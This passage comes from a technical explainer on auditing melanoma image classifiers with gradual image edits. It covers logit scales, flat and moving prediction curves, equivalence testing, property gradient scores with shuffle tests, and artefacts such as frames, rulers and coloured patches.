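Rotating Sample 1 changed the logit about as much as adding brown patches to Sample 3 did. Stieler and colleagues treated the first result as a flat curve and the second as evidence that the network uses colour. No single logit threshold could reasonably separate the two. The largest change in the table came from shifting an image, which should have had no effect.

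These logit changes are only approximate, because the logit of an average probability differs from the average of the logits. For instance, if 7% of the shifted images of Sample 2 fell to 0.04 and the rest didn't change, the average logit fell by only 0.47, not 1.27. Testers who have the individual outputs should convert each one to a logit before averaging. Even so, the predictions must have changed somewhat for most of the images or a lot for a few, so neither of these two curves can have been flat.

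The choice of scale also affects how erratic a curve looks. If the logit varies by up to 1 in either direction, a prediction that starts at 0.972 stays between 0.927 and 0.990, while one that starts at 0.460 ranges from 0.24 to 0.70. The rotation and shift curves of Samples 3 and 4 may therefore look erratic partly because they start near the middle of the scale. Only the individual outputs could show whether the network was really less stable on those lesions.

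Logits also have drawbacks. If a product rounds its output to three decimals, 0.999 can stand for anything from 0.9985 to 0.9995, a range of 1.1 logits, and 1.000 has no finite logit. A drop from 0.999 to 0.997 is also 1.1 logits, yet it would hardly change what a doctor does. Logits are the better scale for judging whether a classifier responded, but the probability and the decision threshold are needed to judge whether the response matters for the patient.

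### What the shapes can mean

The table below assumes a curve of melanoma logits. With two classes, the nevus logit gives the same curve upside down.

| Shape | What it supports | Main rival explanation | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady movement in the predicted direction | The classifier responds to something the edit changed. | Cross-talk: the edit also changed another feature. | Measure other features in the edited images. |
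| Steady movement the wrong way | The classifier uses the feature differently from clinicians. | The tester chose the wrong direction. | Review the clinical evidence for the direction. |
| A fall on both sides of the original | Both changes make the lesion look less like a melanoma to the classifier. | The edits leave unrealistic traces. | Leave similar traces without changing the feature. |
| Flat | The classifier did not respond to this edit on this image. | Saturation, a weak edit, or effects that cancel out. | Use a stronger edit, another lesion, or two edits at once. |
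| Sudden step | A small change in the feature matters at one point. | The edited image itself changes abruptly there. | Inspect the images on both sides of the step. |
| Scatter | The output depends on details other than the strength. | The edit contains random elements. | Fix the random elements and repeat. |

A prediction that moves steadily as a feature is turned up is the most convincing result, but cross-talk, where the edit also changes other features, can produce the same curve. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, made their images with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into pictures. They had a control for how strongly the image should show each of seven dermoscopic features, and a separate network measured what had actually changed. Turning up irregular pigmentation raised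 the pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations, but it raised the blue-white veil score by 7.2. The outputs of six melanoma classifiers rose by an average of 2.77 logits.

When the researchers estimated how much each measured change contributed to that rise, the veil accounted for only 3% to 18% of the response. Overall colour contributed about as much as pigmentation. The estimate is rough, since the measured changes explained at most 29% of the variation in the output. Still, it suggests that a tester can't judge the effect of cross-talk by its size in the image, because a classifier may react more strongly to a small side effect than to a large one.

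If a curve falls on both sides of the original image, dropping at the mildest edit and then staying level, the cause is probably the processing, since changing the feature further makes no difference. A tester can check this by passing the original through the editing program at strength 0. A gradual fall is harder to attribute to the processing, and it can be reasonable. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, give the example of an age classifier and a young person whose brown hair gradually turns grey and then white. The predicted age might rise at first and then fall again, because some young people bleach their hair. The melanoma curve for boundary could similarly peak at the original, because experts find a partly sharp edge more suspicious than one that is sharp or blurred all round.

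A step in the curve can come from plotting probabilities instead of logits. If the logit rises evenly from −6 to 6, the probability stays below 0.1 for almost the first third of the curve and above 0.9 for almost the last third. The plot then seems to show a threshold in the middle, although the classifier responded equally to each increase in strength. A step that remains in logits is more likely to be real, unless the image also changes abruptly at that point, for instance because a patch becomes large enough to touch the rim.

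The random brown patches of 2021 are likely to produce scatter. A better design would draw one set of patches and increase only their opacity along the curve, then repeat the test with other sets. Each curve would show the effect of opacity, and the differences between curves would show the effect of placement. Rahman and colleagues similarly used the same starting noise for all images along a curve.

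### Why a flat curve does not rule a feature out

A classifier can use a feature and still give a flat curve if another feature is enough to support the same prediction. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a small network that adds two inputs but cannot go above 1:

y = min(i₁ + i₂, 1)

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting only one of them to 0 leaves the output at 1, so testing one input at a time would suggest that neither matters. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

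A melanoma classifier could use colour and still give a flat curve as the colour is evened out. This would happen if uneven colour and an irregular pigment network were each enough for a high score, and the network stayed visible. Plotting logits instead of probabilities wouldn't help, because the score reaches its ceiling inside the classifier, before the conversion to a probability. The tester has to remove both features together or find a lesion that has only one of them.

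The opposite arrangement is y = min(i₁, i₂), where the output is high only if both inputs are. Adding one feature to a lesion that has neither then does not change the output. A feature can therefore seem unimportant when the tester adds it to nevi and important when they remove it from melanomas, or the other way round.

The starting point also matters when a model uses tables of patient data instead of images. *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, a textbook chapter, shows the curves of a model that predicts cervical cancer from risk factors. For most women, the predicted risk rises around the age of 50. For the few whose predicted risk is already high at a young age, it hardly changes as age increases. Someone who looked only at those few women might conclude that the model ignores age.

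Cross-talk can also flatten a curve. When Rahman and colleagues turned up the control for blood vessels in their images, the melanoma logit of the six classifiers rose by only 0.29 on average, and almost all of the rise came from one type of neural network. But the same control also made the pigment network less visible. They estimated that the vessels themselves raised the logit by 0.40 to 1.25, while unintended decreases in other features lowered it by 0.12 to 0.77. The classifiers probably responded to blood vessels, and the side effects concealed much of the response.

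Finally, the edit may be too weak, or it may not change the feature's score at all, as when brown patches are added to a lesion that already has both browns. A tester should measure the feature in the edited images before interpreting a flat curve. In the diffusion study, three of the seven controls (veil, streaks, and dots and globules) did not consistently raise their own feature's score more than the other controls did, so a flat curve for one of them would be weak evidence about the classifier.

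### Why a moving curve does not show clinical reasoning

A dermatologist who counts colours looks for several distinct shades in one lesion. But if the even tint is lighter than the lesion, a classifier that measured only average brightness would also produce a smooth colour curve in the predicted direction. Rahman and colleagues found that making the image lighter by 10 points on a 100-point scale lowered the melanoma logit by 0.23 to 0.60 in the classifiers they tested. Using the lesion's own average colour as the tint would keep this effect small.

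Features with no medical meaning can produce equally orderly curves. Some photographs in the ISIC archive show colourful patches next to the lesion, and the lesion in these photographs is nearly always a nevus. Penzel and Denzler trained networks on a collection in which half of the nevi had such patches, then gradually blended patches into ten melanoma images that the networks had classified correctly. The average prediction of one of these networks moved from melanoma to nevus, while that of a network trained without patches barely changed.

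The curve can also move when a network is unbiased. In another experiment, the same researchers trained three networks to distinguish cats from dogs. One learned from ordinary pictures, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs. As the researchers darkened a dog's fur in one picture, the cat score rose even for the network trained on ordinary pictures, but that network still predicted "dog". Both biased networks changed their predicted class at some point along the curve. The slope alone would have been a poor guide to which networks relied on fur colour.

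Even classifiers that have learned nothing about melanoma can respond to an edit, as Rahman and colleagues observed in networks trained on shuffled diagnoses, though those responses were generally weak. If the curve moves, the safest conclusion is that this classifier's output depends on something the edit changed in this image. Further tests are needed to determine whether that something is the clinical feature, and whether the classifier combines it with other signs as a dermatologist would.

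### Images unlike any in training

Training shapes a classifier's output on images similar to the training set, but nothing ensures that its output on very different images makes sense. ICE plots have the same weakness. The scikit-learn software library's documentation page *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* warns that changing one of several correlated features creates "absurd data points", such as a person two metres tall who weighs 30 kilograms.

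Goldstein and colleagues show how such points can mislead. They trained a neural network to predict the quality ratings of 5,000 Portuguese white wines. For many low-alcohol wines, the predicted rating fell and then rose as the pH increased. But the data contained no low-alcohol wines in the pH range where the curve rose. The network had probably carried over the pattern from stronger wines. The researchers recommend marking the real value on every curve so that readers can see which parts the data support.

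Only the original image on a prediction curve is certain to be real. Even a perfect edit can produce a combination of features that is rare in the network's training data. For example, one Vienna camera system supplied very few of the melanomas in HAM10000. If a tester adds flawless melanoma colours to a nevus from that system, an unexpected output could come from the rare pairing of lesion and background rather than from the colours.

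Generated images can also have this problem. In the first images from the diffusion model, 78.5% to 84.8% had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real photographs. This happened because the average values of the random starting noise largely determined the colour of the finished image. After Rahman and colleagues corrected the noise, the share fell to between 6.6% and 13.3%. Changing the overall colour while keeping the noise pattern and all seven settings the same moved the classifiers' logits by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, so the effect of a colour error could have been mistaken for a response to a dermoscopic feature.

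A classifier can be confident even when an image shows something it wasn't trained on. Young and colleagues took a network trained on melanomas and nevi and tested it on two other kinds of lesion: actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage) and seborrheic keratoses (harmless warty growths). When the network misclassified these lesions as melanomas, its confidence was about as high as it was for real melanomas.

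Milder edits stay closer to real photographs but are more likely to be too weak to cause a response. A tester can therefore measure properties of each edited image, such as average colour and contrast, and mark the edit strengths at which these measurements leave the range found in real lesions. A response within that range is good evidence that the classifier responds to the edited feature. If the output changes only beyond the range, the classifier may be reacting to how unusual the image looks. A flat curve is more informative if it stays flat up to the edge of the range.

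### How much change counts as none

To call a curve flat, the tester needs a tolerance. The variation between repeated photographs of the same lesion is a natural starting point, but the comparison has to use logits. *Autonomous robotic ultrasound scanning system* reports a standard deviation of 0.003 in the malignancy probabilities for repeated robotic scans of one benign lesion. The average probability was only about 0.01, so this is roughly 0.29 logits. For a lesion with a probability near 0.5, the same variation in logits would change the probability by about 0.07, so a tolerance of 0.003 would be far too strict.

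A tolerance based on repeated photographs can also be too generous, because retaking a photograph is often enough to change the predicted class. The reader therefore also has to consider the distance to the decision threshold. Young and colleagues used a threshold of 0.209 on one collection and 0.310 on another. A lesion with a melanoma probability of 0.35 lies 0.71 logits above the first threshold but only 0.18 above the second. A fall of 0.3 logits, to a probability of 0.285, would change the predicted class at the second threshold but not at the first.

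*Analytical Validation of Multimodal AI Test Predicting Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* describes a similar situation in a different field. Two laboratories with different scanners obtained very similar risk scores, and the cases they classified differently all lay near the threshold. No tolerance above zero can prevent flips in such cases. It is more useful to apply one tolerance in logits to all lesions and to report flips separately, with each lesion's distance from the threshold.

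Comparing a single curve with the tolerance requires no statistics if the classifier always gives the same output for the same image. The tester finds the largest change from the original prediction, in either direction, and checks whether it exceeds the tolerance.

A tester needs statistics to draw conclusions about lesions beyond those tested. A difference that is not statistically significant does not show that an edit has no effect, though it is commonly read that way. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that the same result can occur when there is a real effect but too few measurements to detect it. Young's team, for example, concluded that the network's confidence was similar for keratoses and melanomas because the differences were not significant (P = 0.754 and 0.480), but that alone does not establish similarity.

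Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the average change is at least as large as the tolerance δ, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives the formulas for the usual method, known as two one-sided tests. For N lesions with an average logit change M and a standard deviation SD, they are

t₁ = (M + δ) / (SD/√N) and t₂ = (M − δ) / (SD/√N)

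The edit counts as having no relevant average effect if t₁ is high enough and t₂ is low enough. At the usual 5% level, this happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the average change lies entirely between −δ and δ.

Suppose a quarter turn changes the logit by −0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the tolerance is 0.3. The conclusion depends on the number of lesions.

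| Lesions | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference from zero? | Equivalent within ±0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.40 to 0.30 | no | no |
| 40 | −0.21 to 0.11 | no | yes |
| 1,000 | −0.08 to −0.02 | yes | yes |

With 10 lesions, the test is inconclusive, although the result of an ordinary test would be "no significant effect". With 1,000 lesions, the test shows a real effect that is too small to matter. The tester would need about 35 lesions, by Lakens's approximation, for an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true average change were zero. Halving the tolerance would raise that number to about 137.

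Sources differ on when to choose the tolerance. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) requires it before the experiment and recommends publishing the confidence interval next to it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of language models with more than 11,000 paired trials, instead reports the smallest tolerance that its data would support. For the 40 lesions above, that would be 0.21, and readers would have to decide for themselves whether that is small enough. A tester who plans to pass or fail a classifier should set the tolerance first, because it would be easy to choose one that gives the preferred answer after seeing the results.

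Equivalence on average is weak evidence that predictions for individual patients are stable. If the changes in the example are normally distributed, the predictions for about 62% of the lesions change by more than 0.3 logits, some up and some down, even though the average easily passes the test. The tester should therefore also count the lesions whose largest change exceeds the tolerance. If none of 60 randomly chosen lesions does, the true share of such lesions is below 5% with 95% confidence.

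## Scoring curves and testing them against chance

A tester with hundreds of lesions can't study every prediction curve, so each curve has to be reduced to a few numbers. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2026 version) proposes a score for how much a curve moves and a test of whether the movement could be due to chance. Both need only the classifier's outputs. However, the score ignores the direction of the movement, which the clinical hypotheses depend on.

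### The causal diagram

Penzel and Denzler start from a diagram of what determines a classifier's output. Every image has a true label Y, such as melanoma, and a property X, such as uneven colour, and the two may be correlated. The training images and their labels shape the network's weights. The weights and a new image determine the output Ŷ. For any classifier that does better than guessing, the diagram has an arrow from Y to Ŷ. The tester wants to know whether it also has one from X to Ŷ.

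To test whether a classifier responds to a property, such as the number of colours in a lesion, the tester sets that property to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the image alone. This is written do(X := x). Comparing existing photographs isn't enough, since multicoloured lesions may get higher melanoma probabilities than plain ones because more of them are melanomas and show other signs of it. The classifier's weights stay fixed during the test, so any change in its output must come from the edit, though possibly from a side effect of it.

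The diagram belongs to a theory of causation that sorts questions into three levels: what goes together, what happens if someone changes something, and what would have happened in an observed case if something had been different. Only questions on the third level are strictly counterfactual. Penzel and Denzler place their method on the second level, as an intervention. According to a theorem in this theory, data from one level generally can't answer questions on a higher one. This is a concern for image generators, which can learn what goes together in photographs without learning what an intervention would change.

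### Three sources of altered images

On the project page for the paper, Penzel and Denzler recommend taking new photographs where feasible, because the photographer controls everything in the scene and the images contain few artefacts. A clinician can't make a patient's mole one even colour for a photograph, but can vary an irrelevant dimension such as rotation by turning the dermatoscope a few degrees at a time. Unlike digitally rotated images, these photographs have no corners that software had to fill in.

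Hand-made edits, such as the 2021 tints and patches, are the next option. Designing them takes expert knowledge, but the tester knows exactly which pixels the program changed.

The remaining option is to give an image-editing network a written instruction, such as "change the fur color to black". These networks build a picture by removing noise in many rounds. In each round, the network estimates the noise once with the instruction c and once without it, and combines the two estimates:

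e′ = e(∅) + s · (e(c) − e(∅))

The guidance scale s sets how strongly the instruction affects the image. In their main example, Penzel and Denzler raised it from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which gave 92 versions of one photograph.

Equal steps in s don't change the feature by equal amounts. The paper's supplement shows that, with the same settings, the fur of some animals changes early in the series and that of others much later. The editor also failed at some tasks. When asked to adjust the background brightness without changing the fur, it barely affected the background of one picture and altered the animal instead, and in another it replaced the animal. Penzel and Denzler then wrote a program that brightened or darkened the pixels near the edge of the frame. A subtly altered pigment network would be harder to spot than a replaced dog, and probably only a dermatologist would notice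 it.

### The property gradient magnitude

The score is the average steepness of the curve, with every slope counted as positive:

E[|∇ₓF|] = (1/N) Σ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)|

N is the number of images on the curve, Iₓ is the image at strength x, and F is the classifier's output. Penzel and Denzler call the result the expected property gradient magnitude. They estimate the slope at each inner point as half the difference between the outputs at its two neighbours. The first and last points have only one neighbour, so the slope there is the difference between the outputs at the point and that neighbour.

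Suppose a tester evens out the colour of a melanoma in four steps and the classifier returns the following melanoma probabilities.

| Image | Probability | Slope | Size of slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.97 | 0.95 − 0.97 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.95 | (0.80 − 0.97)/2 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 0.80 | (0.55 − 0.95)/2 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.55 | (0.40 − 0.80)/2 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.55 | 0.150 |

The sizes add up to 0.655, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.131. The output changes by about 13 percentage points per step. (The same formula works on logits, where the score is 0.89.)

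Because the score is a change per step, it depends on how finely the tester divides the edit. If the tester added four images that fell exactly halfway between these five on the curve, the curve would look the same, but its score would drop to 0.068. Two scores are comparable only if their curves have the same number of steps over the same range. Dividing each slope by the step width, in units of perturbation strength, removes most of this dependence, but scores for colour change and blur still aren't directly comparable because their units differ.

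### The shuffle test

A high score can come from noise, since a curve that jumps at random is steep nearly everywhere. Penzel and Denzler therefore test whether the order of the outputs matters. They randomly reassign the outputs to the edit strengths, recompute the score, and repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled curves at least as extreme as the real one. They call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.01.

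A smooth curve usually scores lower than its shuffled versions, because shuffling puts distant values next to each other and makes the curve steeper. In the order 0.97, 0.40, 0.80, 0.95, 0.55, the five probabilities above score 0.291 instead of 0.131, and the average over all possible orders is 0.216. In many other permutation tests, a real effect scores higher than the shuffled data. A tester who looked only for unusually high scores here would count the shuffled scores at or above the real one. The p-value would then be near 0 for a regular zigzag but near 1 for a smooth response, which would look less significant than noise.

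The comparison has to cover both tails, because a significant curve can score unusually low for its set of outputs, as a smooth curve does, or unusually high, as a regular zigzag does. Noise falls somewhere in between. The pseudo-code in the supplement doesn't specify one or two tails, but the accompanying text calls the test two-sided. In the supplement's examples, the test detects a wave, a parabola and a sudden step, but not random noise. Pearson's correlation, the usual measure of a straight-line trend, would miss a symmetric parabola.

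Five images are too few for this test. Their outputs can be arranged in only 120 orders, and eight of those, including the real one, share the lowest score of 0.131. The lower-tail p-value is therefore 8/120, or 0.067, no matter how many times the program shuffles them.

The p-value doesn't depend on the size of the response. If every change along a curve were a thousand times smaller, the real and shuffled scores would shrink together and the p-value would stay the same. Neighbouring images on a curve are nearly identical, so a classifier that responds to the edit at all will usually give a smooth curve, which is significant if it has enough points.

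Another of Penzel and Denzler's experiments shows how easily a curve can test as significant. They trained eight types of network to tell young faces from old ones, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. Before training and after each of 100 rounds, they measured each network's response to greying one person's hair. By the counts in the supplement, 1,495 of the 1,616 curves were significant. One network stayed at about chance, with an accuracy of 50.25% and an average score of 0.00001, yet 19 of its 101 curves were significant.

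The test is more informative when each image is randomised separately, as with the 2021 brown patches. Neighbouring images then have patches in different places, so the scoring curve is no longer guaranteed to be smooth. A significant result would show that the strength of the edit affected the score despite this random variation.

### Cats and dogs with a planted bias

Penzel and Denzler checked the score on their three cat and dog networks, two of which had been trained on pictures with a deliberate link between fur colour and animal. Both biased networks were right about 93% of the time on pictures that followed the colour pattern in their training data, and less than half the time on pictures with the opposite pattern. The next table gives the scores for one picture of a light-furred dog.

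| Training pictures | Fur colour | Background brightness | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | none |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | fur only |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | fur only |

All six results were significant, including the background score of 0.00006. If that curve also had 92 images, the output moved by only about half a percentage point over the whole edit. Significance here means that the output changed systematically with the edit, so a tester still has to judge whether the change was large enough to matter.

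Fur colour scored far higher than background for every network, as it should have. But the score barely distinguished the biased networks from the ordinary one, even though only the biased ones changed their predicted class. A score of 0.0099 over 92 images means the cat probability moved by roughly 0.9 in total. The ordinary network's cat probability never reached 0.5, so it must have fallen as well as risen, and the score adds both movements.

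Averaging the scores over many pictures made the networks easier to tell apart. When Penzel and Denzler lightened the fur of all the dark cats in the test set, the ordinary network had an average score of 0.0015, while the two biased networks had averages of 0.0047 and 0.0031. The ordinary network also had the lowest average in the other three combinations of animal and fur colour.

### Coloured patches beside a lesion

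The experiment with coloured patches used a bias found in real data. Penzel and Denzler tried five different patches on each of the ten melanoma images and scored four types of network, trained with or without patches beside the nevi. They also scored a set of networks trained only on everyday photographs.

| Network | Trained with patches | Trained without patches | Everyday photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
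| ResNet18 | 0.00531 | 0.00061 | 0.00062 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00495 | 0.00018 | 0.00066 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00519 | 0.00001 | 0.00081 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00208 | 0.00016 | 0.00129 |

Training with patches raised the score of every network, by a factor of nearly nine for ResNet18 and much more for ConvNeXt-S. The last column is a useful reference because its networks could not have learned to associate patches with nevi, so their scores reflect only a general sensitivity to large blocks of colour. ViT-B/16, the only transformer of the four, had the lowest score among the biased networks and was the only one whose average prediction remained melanoma.

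On test images that included patches, the biased ResNet18 was right 89.1% of the time and the unbiased one 85.9%. Without patches, the biased network dropped to 82.8% and the unbiased one reached 86.7%. A hospital that compared the two by accuracy on a test set containing the same patches would have preferred the biased network.

Adding the patch is a cleaner test than the 2021 colour edits. The patch lies beside the lesion, so it doesn't change the lesion's colours or structures, and no clinician would argue that it should count towards the diagnosis.

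Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with heat maps by using each to predict whether an edit would change a network's output. On the skin lesion networks, their score was right 93% to 96% of the time, and the best heat-map method was right about 80% of the time. On the biased cat and dog networks, their score was right 82% to 84% of the time, against at most 68% for heat maps. The comparison favours the score because it is calculated from the network's outputs on the edited images, which already provide most of the information needed for the prediction. A tester who has those outputs can check them directly for a flip.

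### Orientation on a turntable

Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus, each through a full turn on a turntable. They used CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a written description, to compare the photographs with ten descriptions of each animal. The stegosaurus matched its own descriptions best from the side and worst from the front or back. All the scores were significant, but CLIP matched every toy to the right animal throughout the turn.

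The stegosaurus scored 0.00140 for its own descriptions. This score can't be compared with those of the skin lesion networks, because CLIP returns a similarity instead of a probability, and the similarities ranged only from about 0.2 to 0.35.

Unlike rotating a finished image, turning an object on a turntable brings new sides of it into view. A front view of a stegosaurus hides most of its outline, so some loss of confidence is reasonable. Turning a dermatoscope over a mole reveals nothing new, so the same loss would be harder to justify.

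### Direction and the causal concept effect

Reversing the curve from 0.97 to 0.40 leaves its score unchanged at 0.131. A network that takes uneven colour as a sign of melanoma and one that takes it as a sign of a harmless mole could therefore get identical scores. The score can show that a classifier responds to a relevant dimension, but not whether the response agrees with clinical knowledge.

An older measure keeps the direction. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, compare the average output with a feature present and with it absent:

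CaCE = E[F(I) | do(X = 1)] − E[F(I) | do(X = 0)]

For the five-point curve, with the fully evened-out image as X = 1, the difference is 0.40 − 0.97 = −0.57. The minus sign is clinically important because it shows that a more even colour lowered the predicted probability of melanoma.

Goyal and colleagues tested the measure on pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Recolouring the bars had zero effect, so the network had learned to ignore colour even though it could have relied on it. The coloured-patch networks, by contrast, did learn the correlation in their training data. A bias in a dataset is therefore a reason to test whether a classifier has learned it.

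The causal concept effect compares only the ends of the curve, so it can miss changes in between. After a full turn on the turntable, the object is back where it started, so the difference is zero even though the output changed along the way. The supplement gives the example of a drug that helps at a moderate dose but not at a very high one. With only two images, the property gradient magnitude is the size of the difference between their outputs, so it extends the causal concept effect to gradual edits but loses the sign.

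When the slopes are averaged with their signs, rises and falls cancel, so the score depends on little more than the difference between the curve's two ends. Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024), in *Facing Asymmetry*, used such a signed average to study how facial symmetry affects 17 classifiers of facial expressions. The signs let them report that all 17 gave lower outputs for less symmetrical faces, which the unsigned score could not have shown. But a curve that rose and then fell by the same amount would have scored about zero.

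When an edit's strength runs from −1 to 1, it is better to report the signed change on each side of the original image. The table does this for five hypothetical lesions, with melanoma probabilities at strengths −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and a decision threshold of 0.5.

| Lesion | Probabilities | From −1 to 0 | From 0 to 1 | Magnitude | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97, 0.95, 0.80, 0.55, 0.40 | −0.17 | −0.40 | 0.131 | yes |
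| B | 0.40, 0.55, 0.80, 0.95, 0.97 | +0.40 | +0.17 | 0.131 | yes |
| C | 0.60, 0.75, 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 | +0.30 | −0.30 | 0.120 | no |
| D | 0.70, 0.30, 0.70, 0.30, 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | yes |
| E | 0.52, 0.51, 0.495, 0.485, 0.48 | −0.025 | −0.015 | 0.010 | yes |

If the edit is meant to make the lesion look more like melanoma, only B behaves as predicted. The magnitude doesn't distinguish B from A, but the signed changes do, and they also show the peak in C. The signed changes don't show the movement in D, and the magnitude reflects it only at the ends, because the slope at each inner point is calculated from its two neighbours, which have the same value. On a zigzag of 92 images, the score would fall to about 0.009 even though every step changed the output by 0.40. The supplement avoids this problem in its own zigzag example by using the difference between each point and the next.

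### Combining many images

The five lesions also show that an average can hide effects on individual images. From one end of the scale to the other, the melanoma probability changes by −0.57, +0.57, 0, 0 and −0.04. The average change is only −0.008, even though the predicted class flips for four of the five lesions. A summary of many images should therefore give the average signed change, the average magnitude and the share of lesions whose predicted class flips.

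The tester should calculate the magnitude for each lesion before averaging, because averaging the curves first cancels opposite movements and makes the score too low. Penzel and Denzler found lower scores for curves averaged over ten pictures than for their single example, and they attribute the gap to pictures that respond at different points in the series. That can't fully explain the gap, because if every curve only rises, the score of the average curve equals the average of the scores, wherever the rises begin. Either some curves moved in opposite directions at the same strength, or the other pictures produced weaker responses.

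Statistical tests across lesions need one value per lesion, because the images along a curve are all edits of the same lesion and so are not independent observations. If a tester treats 1,000 outputs from 20 lesions, with 50 images each, as separate cases, the margin of error can be about seven times too small. A shuffle test on a single curve doesn't replace a test across lesions, because its result applies only to that curve.

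The same applies to other repeats. The patch experiment produced 50 curves per network from ten melanomas, so the tester should first average the five curves for each melanoma. In HAM10000, several photographs may show the same lesion, and these also count as one observation.

The hair experiment shows how much results can differ between lesions. Greying the hair of one young person often changed a network's prediction. For another, the same instruction had hardly any effect on most of the networks. Penzel and Denzler suggest that other features associated with youth, such as makeup, may have dominated in that picture. Adding steps to the first person's curve would not have made it possible to predict the second person's.

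With one signed value per lesion, a sign test can check the predicted direction. If an edit had no consistent effect, each lesion's score would be equally likely to rise or fall, and the probability of at least 17 of 20 independent lesions changing in the predicted direction would be 0.0013. The test ignores the size of the changes, so a classifier whose scores all moved by just 0.001 in the predicted direction would pass. A report therefore has to give the average change and the share of flips alongside the p-value.

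## Other ways to find out which features a classifier uses

A hand-written edit can test only a feature that the tester has thought of and knows how to draw. No simple program can make a patient look ten years older, and changing asymmetry or skin texture convincingly is almost as hard. Several other methods avoid this limit, but they don't all measure the same thing, and their findings on colour seem at first to contradict each other.

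### Editing one lesion interactively

*LIMEcraft*, the 2021 editing tool, lets a user outline a lesion and then change its red, green and blue values, enlarge it, rotate it, move it or delete it. The tool fills any hole this leaves using the surrounding pixels, and lists the class probabilities before and after the edit. The user doesn't have to write code, so a dermatologist could test a suspicion about a classifier directly.

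The demonstration used one photograph of a nevus and a MobileNet that chose among seven kinds of lesion.

| Edit | Most probable class | Nevus probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | nevus | 54.8% |
| Lesion recoloured | benign keratosis (99.8%) | at most 0.2% |
| Lesion enlarged | melanoma (52.9%) | about 46% |
| Hair removed | melanoma | 33.5% |

All three edits changed the network's prediction, but it had predicted nevus only narrowly before the edits. Enlarging the lesion lowered the nevus probability by only 8.5 percentage points. Recolouring had a large effect by any measure, lowering the nevus logit by at least 6.4. The test used only one new colour at one strength, so it can't show whether a milder, more realistic change would have mattered.

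The combined edit mentioned earlier moved the lesion 10 pixels right and down, rotated it 180 degrees and changed the colour of the patient's skin. Its large effect led the researchers to suspect a bias. But a combined edit can't show which of its parts was responsible, and changing the skin colour also changes the contrast between skin and lesion. The discussion of the result mentions shape instead of position, so the edit may also have changed a relevant dimension.

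The network was right only 64.6% of the time. Always answering "nevus" would be right slightly more often on a test set with the same mix of lesions as HAM10000, so the experiment is weak evidence about skin classifiers, though it demonstrates the tool well. Interactive editing also makes it easy to keep trying edits until one flips the prediction, and reporting only that flip would exaggerate how sensitive the classifier is.

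Twenty people tried the tool on everyday photographs. They valued being able to choose the image regions themselves, but disagreed on whether editing the image made a model's weaknesses easier to find.

### Adding frames, rulers and ink

Testers can add objects other than coloured patches beside a lesion, but they have to decide which ones to try. In *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (2020), Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch used heat maps to find candidates. They compressed each image to 10 numbers and its heat map to 20, and a program sorted the results into four groups. One group consisted mostly of pictures with a black frame, which some dermatoscopes produce. Another contained many pale lesions with a ruler in view.

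They then added frames and ruler marks to 884 images and compared their network's outputs before and after. The network had an AUROC of 0.869. They also added red circles, which do not occur in the skin image collections they considered. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Added object | Average change, benign lesions | Average change, malignant lesions | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
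| Black frame | 32.0 | 30.8 | 63.7 |
| Ruler marks | 1.2 | 2.2 | 22.0 |
| Red circle | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.5 |

The frame shifted predictions towards malignant. The network classified 228 benign lesions as malignant with the frame, up from 31 without it. Mikołajczyk and colleagues put this increase at 22% of the lesions tested. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) reports the same tendency in another model, which often wrongly treated dark corners as a sign of melanoma.

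The red circle is a useful control because the network had never seen one. On average, the ruler changed the output no more than the circle did, so these averages are no evidence that the network had learned anything about rulers in particular. The frame has no such control, and it covers far more of the picture than the small circle. A border of the same size in a colour absent from the data would show how much of the 32 points comes from the black edge and how much from covering so many pixels.

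Other classifiers do respond to rulers. In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) used a diffusion model to add one artefact at a time, producing pairs of images with and without it. Across three collections, classifiers were more sensitive to ink markings, rulers and coloured patches than to the other artefacts. *OASIS* (2026), a paper on synthetic skin artefacts, cites an earlier finding by Winkler and colleagues that surgical markings or scale bars at the edge of the image raise the number of false alarms. These studies differed in their networks, their training images and the way the rulers were drawn, so a tester can't assume that an artefact is harmless just because it didn't affect another classifier.

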